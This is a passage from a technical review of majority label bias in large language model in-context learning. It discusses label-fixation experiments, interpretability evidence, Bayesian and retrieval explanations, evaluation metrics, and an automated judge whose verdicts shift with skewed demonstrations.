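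A second experiment tested whether these heads cause part of the bias. Yu and Ananiadou put the demonstrations in random order, removed one at random and amplified what the heads copied from the rarer label. This reduced the accuracy changes caused by the imbalance by 29% in Llama-7B and 15% in GPT-J, averaged over five datasets, although the changes in GPT-J became larger on financial news. The heads seem to cause some of the bias, but most of it remained.

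### When every demonstration has the same label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) studied the extreme case, in which one label is missing from the prompt. The main task was to name an animal from a description, as in "barks, fetches sticks: dog". Liu gave six base models eight demonstrations whose labels were either balanced or all "cat", and then tested them on descriptions of dogs.

| Model | Accuracy on dogs, balanced labels | Accuracy on dogs, all labels "cat" |
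|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53% | 0% |
| Pythia-1B | 56% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 0% |

The scores cover only the class missing from the uniform prompts. A model that answers "cat" every time gets 0% by this measure but 50% on a test set with equal numbers of cats and dogs. Liu chose the measure because cat descriptions would be trivially easy to classify after eight "cat" labels, so including them would hide the failure.

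The collapse is clearest in Qwen3-8B. Several smaller models did little better than 50% with balanced labels, and their accuracy varied widely between prompts. Three of the models also failed on sentiment, temperature and size, scoring at least 64 points lower on every task with uniform labels than with balanced ones. Doubling the demonstrations to sixteen did not help Pythia-1B, which still scored 0% with uniform labels, compared with 65% with balanced ones.

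Liu then varied the number of "cat" labels from four to all eight. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on dogs fell from 86% with four "cat" labels to 42% with seven and 0% with eight, so changing the last label lowered accuracy about as much as changing the previous three. Pythia-1B's accuracy fell more smoothly.

Liu used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the vectors in earlier layers, to find where the correct answer disappears. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has sixteen layers, "dog" scored higher than "cat" for nearly all dog descriptions at layers 9 to 11, with either kind of prompt. By layer 14, accuracy with uniform labels had fallen to 0%. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer in its middle layers and then overrides it.

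This conclusion is uncertain for two reasons. With balanced labels, accuracy also fell in the later layers, from nearly 100% to 49%, so some of the override happens without any imbalance. Also, because accuracy was measured only on dog descriptions, a middle layer that favoured "dog" for every input would still score 100%. Scoring cat descriptions at the same layers would show whether the model had recognised the animal.

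The patching results do not depend on the logit lens. For each dog description, Liu took the attention outputs at the final token from a run with balanced labels and inserted them into the run with uniform labels. In Pythia-1B, doing this in layers 7, 10 and 11 raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the balanced run. The recovery was 98%, compared with an average of 18% over all possible sets of three layers. Patching only four of the model's 128 heads recovered 88%. The effect was more spread out in Llama-3.2-1B, where patching five layers recovered 89%.

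These patches show that the attention outputs carry enough information to undo the collapse, but the attention heads involved are not its only cause. When Liu switched off the heads that seemed to promote "cat" most strongly in Pythia-1B, the probability of "dog" stayed near zero and accuracy with balanced labels fell. These heads appear to promote labels in general, and other heads can take over when these are switched off.

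Liu also tried an output correction from Zhao and colleagues, which estimates the model's bias by replacing the query with a meaningless text such as "N/A". The correction raised Pythia-1B's accuracy on the animal task from 0% to 60%. Liu treats the 40 points between this and a perfect score as an effect that the correction cannot remove. However, Pythia-1B had reached only 56% with balanced labels, so the correction restored about as much accuracy as balancing the labels would have. The same correction raised accuracy on an arithmetic task from 0% to 100% but left it at 0% on a negation task. The negation result is better evidence of a failure that involves more than a constant bias.

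### Shifted prior or retrieval?

Liu argues that the model treats the labels in the prompt as a complete list of possible answers and retrieves one of them. On this reading, the model fails to answer "dog" after eight "cat" labels because "dog" is not on the list. In the latent-task account of Xie and colleagues, the eight labels are instead evidence for a task in which the answer is always or nearly always "cat". Both accounts allow for a gradual loss of accuracy while both labels are present, since retrieval can also favour more frequent labels.

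A smooth shift of the prior would have its largest effect at the eighth "cat" label, so the sudden drop there is weaker evidence for retrieval than it seems. By the formula (h + 1)/(n + 2), the expected share of cats is 50% after four "cat" labels out of eight, 80% after seven and 90% after eight. In log-odds, the final step is 0.81, while the three before it average 0.46. As a rough check, suppose the evidence for "dog" in the descriptions follows a bell curve, fitted to Qwen3-8B's 86% with balanced labels and 42% with seven "cat" labels. The same curve predicts about 17% with eight. A smooth shift can therefore explain much of the drop but not all of it.

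Inference can also produce sudden changes if the model is choosing between distinct tasks. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) illustrates this with a toy model in which predictions change sharply once one hypothesis overtakes another. An "always cat" task is a hypothesis of this kind, like the positive-only task for film reviews. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which studies how models learn the structure of graphs from a prompt, gives the number of observations needed to tip the balance as

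N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

where b is the initial log-odds of the hypothesis, γ is the strength of the evidence and α measures how quickly further observations lose value. If b is −3, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, for example, the model tips after nine observations. A sharp drop is therefore compatible with both readings.

Liu's strongest argument for retrieval comes from nonsense labels. When the labels were a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", four models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2%, while the five nonsense words together received 42–67%. Liu argues that a Bayesian model would find such labels uninformative and go back to sensible answers. That objection is good if the model considers only tasks with meaningful labels, but a model that also considers tasks with arbitrary labels could reasonably infer from eight examples that "dog" is not an answer. The remaining 33–58% of the probability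 went to words outside the demonstrated set, so the set did not strictly limit the models' predictions.

An experiment with four animals is harder to reconcile with a closed list. Liu used only cat, bird and fish as labels and again tested descriptions of dogs. Pythia-1B labelled 1% of them correctly, but Llama-3.2-1B labelled 44% correctly and Qwen3-8B 46%. Llama and Qwen seem to have treated the task as naming the animal. Leaving out "dog" still lowered its probability by a factor of 1.6 in Llama and 2.0 in Qwen, compared with a balanced prompt. When all eight labels were the same animal, all three models scored 0%.

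Neither reading, in its simplest form, explains the effect of position. A single "dog" demonstration at the end of an otherwise uniform prompt raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same demonstration at the start had no effect. Both prompts contain the same labels in the same numbers, so each reading needs an additional rule that gives more weight to recent demonstrations.

Liu also argues that a Bayesian calculation would not reach the correct answer in the middle layers and then move away from it. But a network could estimate the evidence from the text first and add the prior later. If so, the middle layers would favour "dog" based on the description alone, and a strong prior for "cat" would then reverse the answer. The logit lens results fit this sequence but do not prove that it occurs.

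Models can also give the same answer to every query even when both labels are equally common in the prompt. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on prompts with eight demonstrations, four for each label. When the labels were "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" to practically every query. A strong built-in preference for "circle" can explain this, but a closed list of labels can't, because "square" was also on the list. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference between the label scores emerged only in the final layers, which is consistent with the model adding a preference late.

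If a shifted prior is the only problem, subtracting the same amount from every query's log-odds should restore the correct answers. Guo and Yuan subtracted the average log-odds of the test batch in 45 collapsed cases. All 45 returned to a balanced mix of labels, but moving the average to zero nearly guarantees that. Accuracy recovered in 36 cases. In the other nine, the scores no longer contained useful information about the query, so the shifted prior was not the only problem.

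Both readings may describe real parts of the computation. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that some heads keep the final token's vector within the space of the task's labels, while others turn it towards the correct label. The first group could narrow the options to plausible labels, and the second could select among them. Gao and Gao describe the process they traced as retrieval, but their attention formula combines label counts with evidence from the text in the same way as Bayes' rule.

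When a prompt contains every class, both readings predict a bias towards the more frequent labels, so the choice between them makes little practical difference. It matters more when a class is missing. If the model can infer the missing label from the others, as Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B often did with "dog", correcting for the shifted prior may recover more of the right answers. Otherwise, the prompt needs an example of that class.

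## Changing the mix of labels in the prompt

Published measurements of majority label bias seem to disagree. Zhao and colleagues found GPT-3 heavily biased towards the more common label, while *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* concludes that imbalance matters little. Some of this disagreement comes from real differences between models, and the rest comes from how researchers created the imbalance and scored the predictions.

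### Three ways to create a mismatch

The most direct experiment changes the prompt and keeps the test set fixed. An experimenter might prompt the model with four positive and four negative reviews, then five and three, and so on up to eight and none, and have it classify the same test reviews each time. Each mix needs several random sets of reviews, because the choice of reviews also affects the results. *Beyond Performance* reports that Llama-2 7B's F1 had a standard deviation of about 9 points across five random sets of eight demonstrations. With only one set per mix, an experimenter could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the mix.

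Gao, Zhang and colleagues instead changed the class proportions of the annotated pool and let the usual selection method choose the prompt's examples from it. This is closer to practice but gives the experimenter less control over the mix of labels in each prompt.

Researchers can also leave the prompt alone and resample the test set. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* gives the example of a bank that sorts customer messages. Normally one message in ten is a complaint, but after a service outage the figure is four in ten. To simulate such changes, the researchers draw new class shares q at random and then draw the number of examples of each class:

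q ~ Dirichlet(αLπ)

(n₁, …, n_L) ~ Multinomial(n, q)

Here L is the number of classes, π is the set of class shares in the training data, and n is the size of the test set. The Dirichlet distribution produces random shares that add up to one. The researchers then take n_y examples of each class y from the labelled test set, with replacement. Smaller values of α give larger shifts. With two equally common classes, α = 10 gives the positive share a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points around 50%. At α = 1 every share is equally likely, and at α = 0.1 one class gets more than 90% in about four draws out of five.

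Resampling satisfies the definition of label shift because the examples of each class still come from the same texts. It also takes little compute if every query has the same prompt, because the model's answer to a text does not depend on the rest of the test set and researchers can reuse saved answers. But since the prompt stays the same, resampling alone cannot show how the label mix in a prompt changes the answers. The study of typed decision models applied resampling to models that classify without demonstrations.

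### Why accuracy misleads

With a fixed prompt, the effect of new class shares on accuracy is simple arithmetic:

accuracy = s × positive recall + (1 − s) × negative recall

where s is the positive share of the test set. The worked example in the discussion of Bayes' rule included a classifier that assumed 80% of reviews were positive. It labelled 95% of positive reviews and 62% of negative ones correctly. Its scores on three test sets would be as follows.

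| Measure | 80% positive | 50% positive | 20% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89% | 79% | 69% |
| Macro-F1 | 81% | 78% | 66% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| AUROC | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Share labelled positive | 84% | 67% | 49% |

The classifier is the same in every column. An unbiased classifier scores 84% regardless of the class shares. The biased classifier beats it on the mostly positive test set because its bias toward the positive label matches the data there. An experimenter who used only that test set might conclude that a skewed prompt improves the model, but on the mostly negative set the same prompt would appear to lower the score by 15 points.

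In one task from *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026), GPT-4o had to infer from a student's conversations with an AI whether the student was a "sensing" or an "intuitive" learner. Adding labelled examples to the prompt raised its accuracy from 70% to 73%, but always choosing the more common type would have scored 74.5%. The F1 score weighted by class size fell from 68% to 63%. Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy were substantially lower than the weighted F1, so the model still did not recognise both types reliably.

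Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight, but it still depends on the class shares in the test set. F1 is calculated partly from precision, the share of a label's predictions that are correct, and precision falls as a class becomes rarer. Macro-F1 scores from test sets with different class shares are therefore not directly comparable. Balanced accuracy and AUROC don't depend on class shares, and comparing them helps to identify how a skewed prompt has affected predictions. If balanced accuracy falls while AUROC stays the same, the decision threshold has moved. If both fall, the model has also become worse at telling the classes apart.

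### Measuring the bias directly

*Beyond Performance* proposes two measures of label bias itself. The relative standard deviation, or RSD, describes how unequal the accuracies of the classes are:

RSD = √[(1/|Y|) Σ (acc_y − acc)²] / acc

where |Y| is the number of classes, acc_y the accuracy on class y and acc the overall accuracy. The other measure, BiasScore, uses the model's probabilities:

BiasScore = ½ Σ |p̂(y) − 1/|Y||

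where p̂(y) is the average predicted probability of label y. The average is first taken within each true class and then across classes, so a skewed test set does not distort it. On balanced data, the classifier in the table has an RSD of 0.21 and a BiasScore of about 0.15.

The two measures can diverge. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% on every input, its BiasScore is only 0.05, but its RSD is 1 because it always answers "yes". Across 279 tasks, instruction-tuned Llama-2 models had a lower RSD than the base models but often a higher BiasScore.

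RSD also has weaknesses. It rises when one class is harder to recognise than another, and it is larger for weak models because it divides by accuracy. In Llama-2 7B, prompts with a higher RSD tended to perform worse, with a correlation of −0.74, but part of that correlation comes from the division by accuracy.

With more than two classes, the choice of measure can change which of two sets of predictions has more uneven accuracy across classes. *Discovering the Hidden Role of Gini Index in Prompt-Based Classification* (Lin, 2026) compares two such measures. COBias is the average gap in accuracy between pairs of classes, while the Gini index measures those gaps relative to average accuracy.

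In Lin's examples, Llama-2 13B classified four kinds of news with accuracies of 85%, 98%, 97% and 19%, and Llama-2 70B classified five categories of drug interaction with accuracies of 0%, 87%, 3%, 4% and 20%. COBias is slightly higher for the news task (0.42 against 0.38), but the Gini index is much higher for drug interactions (0.67 against 0.21). The separate accuracies are more informative than either summary. For example, they show that the news classifier mislabelled about four in five technology stories, despite the low Gini index for that task.

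Unequal accuracy across classes could come from the label mix, a built-in preference or a difficult class, and even a perfect measurement of it would not be enough to identify the cause. To isolate the effect of the mix, an experimenter has to compare prompts with different mixes. Ahmad and colleagues did this with their automated judge, so they could attribute any systematic change in its acceptance rate to the examples.

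### GPT-3 and four film reviews

Zhao and colleagues named majority label bias after an experiment with a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They wrote prompts with four reviews from SST-2, varying the balance and order of the labels, and counted how often the model predicted "positive" on a balanced validation set. When one label was more common in the prompt, the model was heavily biased towards it, and accuracy fell sharply.

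The order of the reviews also mattered. After two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, the model's predictions were strongly biased towards "negative". Even after three positive reviews and a final negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. Zhao and colleagues call this tendency to repeat the latest labels recency bias. In another prompt, putting a negative review before a positive one gave an accuracy of 88.5%, while reversing them gave 51.3%.

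Zhao and colleagues looked for the best decision threshold for one prompt that made the model predict "positive" too often. Accuracy reached 94% when they required a probability of 0.68, instead of 0.50, for a positive label. The model could evidently distinguish positive from negative reviews, and most of its errors came from a misplaced threshold. On balanced data, Bayes' rule would put the threshold at 0.68 if the model's prior probability of a positive review were 0.68.

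The bias also appeared in a task without class labels. When GPT-3 completed factual statements after four examples, half of its answers repeated an answer from the examples, although only a quarter of the correct answers did.

The experiments on balance and order used only the small model, but other results suggest that a larger model helped on this task. With eight random SST-2 examples, not balanced by label, average accuracy was 54% for the 2.7-billion-parameter model and 96% for the 175-billion-parameter model. The large model was less reliable at sorting questions into six types, where its average accuracy fell from 60% with four examples to 46% with eight. These averages do not separate the effect of the label mix from the effect of the choice of examples.

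### Five open models and a robustness score

Gupta, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?*, varied the mix much more finely. (They are not the group that ran the coin-flip experiments.) They tested five open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, after training all of them to follow instructions. Each model classified three datasets:

- BoolQ contains yes/no questions about the world, of which 62% have the answer "yes". Each prompt had 50 demonstrations and left out the passages that normally accompany the questions.
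- RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another. Its test set was balanced, and each prompt had 10 demonstrations.
- The third dataset contains tweets about the conspiracy theory that 5G radiation causes COVID-19. The classes are misinformation, counter-misinformation and irrelevant, and each prompt had 28 demonstrations.

For the two-class datasets, Gupta and colleagues tested 11 mixes, raising the share of one label from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. For the tweets, they chose 15 mixes. They ran every mix with and without a sentence that described the task and named the possible labels, and scored the results by F1 weighted by class size.

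They summarised the results in a robustness score:

RB@K = (number of mixes with F1 within K points of the best) / (number of mixes)

They set K to 10. The published scores show that this means ten percentage points of F1, not 10% of the best value. Each cell below gives the score without the task instruction, then with it.

| Model | BoolQ | RTE | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 0.55 → 0.64 | 0.73 → 0.82 | 0.40 → 0.47 |
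| MPT-7B | 0.45 → 0.82 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 0.00 → 0.40 |
| OpenLLaMA-13B | 0.55 → 0.73 | 0.82 → 0.91 | 0.20 → 0.27 |
| MPT-30B | 0.64 → 0.82 | 0.91 → 1.00 | 0.20 → 0.47 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.55 → 0.91 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.53 |

The published 0.00 for MPT-7B should be 0.07, since the best mix always counts. On BoolQ, Falcon-40B stayed within ten points of its best result on 10 of the 11 mixes with an instruction, but on only six without one. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the larger models are considerably robust on two-class tasks and less robust on three-class tasks.

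The score is seriously flawed because it measures each model against its own best result, so a model that performs badly on every mix can score well. On the tweets, with an instruction, OpenLLaMA-13B had a higher F1 than OpenLLaMA-7B on 13 of the 15 mixes and averaged 0.45 against 0.28. Yet its robustness score is lower, 0.27 against 0.47, because its best result was much better and fewer of its other results came within ten points of it. The score also doesn't reflect how far F1 drops beyond those ten points.

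Low F1 scores make some of the other results hard to interpret. Answering "yes" to every BoolQ question would give a weighted F1 of about 0.47, and the two OpenLLaMA models averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. A user choosing between models would learn more from the F1 score on the worst plausible mix of labels.

### How skewed the prompt has to be

*Beyond Performance* found a notable rise in bias only when the labels in the prompt were split seven to one or eight to zero, and F1 followed the same pattern in the Llama-2 and Mistral models it tested. It describes the models as resistant to label imbalance, but a model with no resistance could produce a similar pattern.

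If the classifier from the worked example set its prior to (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h of the n demonstrations are positive, its balanced accuracy would fall slowly at first and faster later.

| Positive and negative demonstrations | Assumed positive share | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 50% | 84.1% |
| 5 and 3 | 60% | 83.6% |
| 6 and 2 | 70% | 82.0% |
| 7 and 1 | 80% | 78.8% |
| 8 and 0 | 90% | 72.1% |

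Each change in the label mix shifts the prior, but a small shift affects only reviews close to the threshold, where the classifier's accuracy was already near chance. Mild imbalance can therefore noticeably bias the predicted share of each label while reducing accuracy only slightly. The study also averaged over prompts that favoured each label in turn, so accuracy losses in one direction and gains in the other could partly cancel out.

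The evidence in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* is weaker than its conclusion suggests. The researchers gave GPT2-Large, GPT2-XL and GPT-J sixteen demonstrations from six datasets. On two-class tasks, GPT-J's macro-F1 was 52.5 with balanced labels and 53.5 with a ratio of about fifteen to one, with standard deviations between 12 and 20 points. Random guessing gives about 50 on balanced data, so GPT-J was barely performing the task and had little accuracy to lose when the labels were imbalanced.

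When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on the same sixteen examples instead of prompting it with them, its macro-F1 fell from 52.4 to 34.3 as the imbalance grew. A classifier that always gives the same label scores about 33, so fine-tuning apparently brought the model close to always giving one label, while prompting did not.

Their explanation is that attention does not follow the label counts. Using film reviews, they compared the total attention on each class's labels as one class grew to ten times the size of the other. In GPT-J, the ratio of the two totals stayed between 0.83 and 0.91. This agrees with Gao and Gao's finding that attention to matching labels levels off as their number grows. But a ratio of totals does not show whether the heads that determine the answer behave the same way.

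### More than two classes

Robustness scores were much lower on the tweets than on the two-class datasets, partly because more of the tweet mixes left out a class. At least one class was missing from 12 of the 15 mixes for the tweets, compared with 2 of the 11 for BoolQ and RTE. Falcon-40B with an instruction had an F1 between 0.72 and 0.74 on the three tweet mixes that contained every class. Its average F1 was 0.65 when one class was missing and 0.55 when two were.

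The low score of 0.53 therefore mainly reflects classes missing from the prompt. The experiment barely tests prompts that contain all three classes in unequal numbers. The most skewed of these had half their examples in one class and a quarter in each of the others. A prompt with 80% in one class and 10% in each of the others could have a much larger effect.

In *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*, GPT-J's macro-F1 on datasets with three to six classes fell from 48.7 with the mildest imbalance to 38.2 with the strongest. The rarest classes in the most imbalanced prompts may have only one or two demonstrations, so the drop could come from poor coverage of those classes as well as from a shifted prior.

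### Task instructions and model size

In Gupta and colleagues' study, adding a task instruction raised every model's robustness score on every dataset. For Falcon-40B on BoolQ, average F1 rose only from 0.59 to 0.61, but its standard deviation across label mixes halved. The instruction helped most when the labels in the prompt were extremely skewed. This may be because, without an instruction, the model has to infer the task and the possible answers from the demonstrations alone.

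The effect of model size is less clear. Gupta and colleagues report that robustness increases with the number of parameters. With an instruction, the average score over the three datasets was 0.62 for MPT-7B and 0.76 for MPT-30B, which supports their conclusion. But OpenLLaMA-13B scored 0.63, no better than the 0.64 of OpenLLaMA-7B. Falcon-40B had the highest average, 0.81, but it comes from another family with different training data.

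Larger size did not protect models in Liu's experiments, where accuracy on the missing class collapsed in every model from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters when all the examples had the same label. Liu tested smaller base models and scored only the class missing from the examples, whereas Gupta and colleagues scored all classes, and single-label prompts made up only a small part of their two-class tests. Their instruction also named every label, including the missing one.

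In the tweet experiments, the instruction seems to matter most. When all 28 demonstrations were irrelevant tweets and the prompt had no instruction, all five models had an F1 between 0.157 and 0.169, close to the 0.167 a model would score by always answering "irrelevant". Falcon-40B did no better than the smallest model. With the instruction, Falcon-40B reached 0.47 and OpenLLaMA-7B 0.31. Larger models may make better use of a task description but be no less likely to repeat a label when the prompt doesn't include one.

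The averages show the same pattern. In highly skewed prompts, leaving out the instruction lowered F1 by about 8% in the 7-billion-parameter models, 14% in the 13-billion-parameter model and 28% in the two largest. Gupta and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to label imbalance without an instruction. However, the larger models also scored higher with the instruction, so their scores had further to fall.

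Sensitivity to the label mix does not consistently follow model size in recent models either. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, had four open models decide whether German tweets were criminal insults or defamation, as about 13% were. They compared prompts with equal numbers of each class and prompts that matched the proportions in the training data. With eight demonstrations, matching those proportions means including about one criminal tweet. Switching between the two mixes had almost no effect on macro-F1 in Gemma-4 26B but a large effect in EuroLLM 22B, a model of similar size. The effect in the smaller Gemma-4 E4B was in between.

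All these prompts included detailed legal instructions, so the presence or absence of an instruction does not fully explain the differences between models. Training may explain some of the differences. *Beyond Performance* also found that instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to imbalance than base models.

### The number and order of demonstrations

Adding demonstrations does not necessarily dilute majority label bias. A larger sample is stronger evidence about the class shares, so a Bayesian reader should trust a skewed sample more as it grows. If h of n demonstrations are positive, the formula (h + 1)/(n + 2) gives the expected positive share. When three quarters of the demonstrations are positive, this share is 67% with four demonstrations, 70% with eight and 72% with sixteen. Even a single demonstration can reduce accuracy. In the smaller GPT-3 model, average accuracy on a 14-class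 topic dataset fell from 36% with no demonstrations to 26% with one. Zhao and colleagues found that such drops occurred because the model often repeated the demonstration's class.

More demonstrations do help in another way, because random draws become less lopsided. If a developer draws from a balanced pool, the chance that one class makes up at least three quarters of the prompt is about 63% with four demonstrations, 29% with eight and 8% with sixteen. A study that draws random prompts of different sizes therefore changes the typical imbalance along with the number of examples. *Beyond Performance* found that RSD fell from at least 0.6 with two or fewer demonstrations to about 0.4 with eight, with little or no improvement after that. That comparison did not hold the mix fixed, so it does not show that longer prompts make a model less sensitive to a given imbalance.

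The effect of order differs between generations of models. GPT-3 favoured the most recent label, while *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* found that Qwen2.5 models given few examples tended to avoid it. Gao and Gao found one possible mechanism for this in Qwen3-4B, where "brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label. An experiment on the label mix therefore has to randomise the order too. If the examples of the rarer class always come last, recency bias will hide majority label bias in a model like GPT-3, while the opposite tendency will exaggerate it in one like Qwen2.5.

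Gnadt and colleagues varied the mix and the order together, placing the criminal tweets first, last or at random. Order usually mattered more when the prompt was balanced and had a negligible effect when the prompt matched the training proportions. The exception was Qwen3.5 9B, for which neither the mix nor the order had much effect alone, but the effect of each depended strongly on the other.

These patterns may not be stable enough to exploit. The label mix and order that did best in cross-validation did worse on the competition's held-out test set than the default, a balanced prompt in random order. A developer who tunes the mix and order on a small labelled sample may be fitting noise.

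### Long prompts and current models

Newer models can process hundreds of labelled examples in one prompt, but few studies isolate the effect of class frequencies in such prompts. *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (2024), which tested tasks with very many classes, reports that performance depends on how the examples are distributed within the prompt. That result does not show the effect of changing only the number of examples per class.

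*Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of learning from a long record of labelled cases. In one, a language model read the cases in its prompt. In the other, the language model only turned each case into numbers, and a separate model trained on structured data made the prediction. When both methods used the same imbalanced records to judge steps of reasoning, the separate model's balanced accuracy was 14.5 points higher on average.

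The records thus contained useful information that prompting failed to extract. The imbalance may have contributed to this failure, but the comparison does not show how much, because it did not vary the class shares alone. Across 50 benchmarks in this study, prompting with examples also lowered average accuracy from 70% to 65% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 53% to 42% for Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it from 74% to 79% for Qwen3.5-27B.

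The experiments that directly vary the label mix tested GPT-3 and open models of up to 40 billion parameters, the newest of which are Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Gnadt and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5, but not in their tests of mix and order. The closest evidence for the strongest current models is the study of approval decisions, in which the labels of past cases influenced some recent models but not others.

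## Why the direction of the skew matters

*Beyond Performance* averaged over prompts that favour each label in turn, which can mislead if the model was already biased towards one label. A skew towards that label adds to the bias, while an equal skew in the other direction may cancel it.

### Adding the two preferences

A built-in label preference and the label shares of the demonstrations both act like prior odds in Bayes' rule. The simplest model of their combined effect is therefore a sum:

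log-odds of "positive" = evidence from the text + built-in preference + effect of the demonstrations

Suppose a model favours "positive" by two to one before it sees any demonstrations, which adds log 2, or 0.69, to every review's log-odds. If three of four demonstrations are positive, the formula (h + 1)/(n + 2) gives a positive share of 67%, which adds another 0.69. If three of four are negative, 0.69 is subtracted instead. The bell-curve classifier from the earlier worked example would give these results on test data that are half positive.

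| Demonstrations | Built-in preference | Effect of demonstrations | Sum | Share labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 positive, 3 negative | +0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 positive, 2 negative | +0.69 | 0 | +0.69 | 58% |
| 3 positive, 1 negative | +0.69 | +0.69 | +1.39 | 67% |

Whether the bias appears to work in only one direction depends on the baseline. Compared with the true labels, the positive skew produces 17 points too many positive labels, while the negative skew produces no excess. But both skews shift predictions by about 8 points from those of the balanced prompt, in opposite directions.

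Demonstrations cannot always cancel a built-in preference. If a model's preference for the positive label were 3 in log-odds, or about 20 to 1, the sum would still be +0.8 even if all eight demonstrations were negative.

### A judge that became too lenient

Ahmad and colleagues tested skews in both directions on their automated judge. A 7-billion-parameter video model answered questions from two datasets, NExT-QA, whose reference answers often have several words, and MSVD-QA, whose reference answers mostly have one. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared each answer with the reference and output "Yes" or "No". Its prompt contained four demonstrations, each with a question, a reference answer, a generated answer and a verdict.

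The researchers used one set of demonstrations with one Yes, two sets with two Yeses each, and one set with three. They kept the 200 answers from each dataset the same, so any change in the verdicts came from the judge's prompt. Two people who could not see the judge's verdicts assessed every answer. They agreed on about 85%, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, settled the rest. Under this human consensus, 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers were accepted.

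| Dataset | Yes verdicts in prompt | Judge's acceptance rate | Gap to consensus (points) | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 of 4 | 58.0% | +1.5 | 33 | 30 |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 (first set) | 55.5% | −1.0 | 40 | 42 |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 (second set) | 55.0% | −1.5 | 33 | 36 |
| NExT-QA | 3 of 4 | 86.0% | +29.5 | 66 | 7 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 of 4 | 64.0% | +0.5 | 31 | 30 |
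| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 (first set) | 61.5% | −2.0 | 35 | 39 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 (second set) | 66.0% | +2.5 | 32 | 27 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 of 4 | 83.0% | +19.5 | 52 | 13 |

The judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the consensus when the prompt contained one or two Yes verdicts, but rose far above the consensus when it contained three. On NExT-QA, the judge with three Yes verdicts in its prompt accepted 66 of the 87 answers that the consensus rejected. A developer who used this prompt would report a much higher score for the video model, although its answers had not changed.

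The judge was unreliable even when its acceptance rate was nearly right. With the first balanced set, it misjudged 82 of the 200 NExT-QA answers, but its false accepts and false rejects almost cancelled out. With the Yes-heavy set, it made 73 errors, which is between the totals for the two balanced sets. The Yes-heavy total also fell between the balanced totals on MSVD-QA. The skew mainly turned false rejects into false accepts, as a shifted threshold would.

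A rough calculation suggests that the rise in acceptance is about as large as Bayes' rule would predict for so weak a judge, so the surprising result is that acceptance did not drop when the demonstrations had three No verdicts. If the scores of acceptable and unacceptable answers follow bell curves of equal width, the error rates with balanced demonstrations imply that the two means are only 0.6 to 0.75 standard deviations apart. Adding 0.69 to every answer's log-odds would then raise acceptance to about 89% on both datasets. Subtracting 0.69 would lower it to about 17% on NExT-QA and 30% on MSVD-QA, but with three No verdicts the judge still accepted 58% and 64%.

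### How strong is the evidence for a one-way effect?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that, within the range they tested, skewed demonstrations can inflate a judge's scores but not deflate them. They used only one set of demonstrations for each skew, and the sets differ in their questions and answers as well as in their number of Yes verdicts. They also kept the order of the demonstrations fixed whenever they reused a set, but that does not make the order comparable between sets.

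The Yes-heavy set also had a different mix of question types. It had two questions about the timing of events and one about causes, while the other sets had one about timing and two about causes. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the result, partly because accuracy differed by only about 9 points between question types. But that difference is between types of question being judged, so it does not rule out a larger effect from the types of question in the demonstrations.

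The content of the demonstrations is a more serious concern. The judge's instructions were to accept both direct matches and answers only indirectly related to the reference. If the Yes-heavy set contained loose matches marked Yes, the judge would have learned a more lenient standard as well as a higher frequency of Yes. Separating the two effects would require several sets with the same label mix.

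Chance variation among the 200 answers cannot explain a rise of 20 to 30 points, but it could hide a small drop, because the 95% margin of error on the gap between judge and consensus is about 8 points with the No-heavy set. A large drop with this set is unlikely. On the much larger full test sets, acceptance with it was 3 points above the average of the balanced sets for NExT-QA and 1 point below it for MSVD-QA. However, the video model also saw the demonstrations, and the researchers confirmed only for the 200-answer samples that its answers stayed the same, so the answers being judged may have differed on the full test sets.

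The researchers also cite results from prompts with a single demonstration as support. On the full test sets, the judge accepted 61% of NExT-QA answers after a Yes demonstration and 56% after a No demonstration, compared with 78% and 71% on MSVD-QA. But two prompts with a No demonstration differed from each other by 6 points on NExT-QA and 12 on MSVD-QA, more than the average difference between Yes and No.

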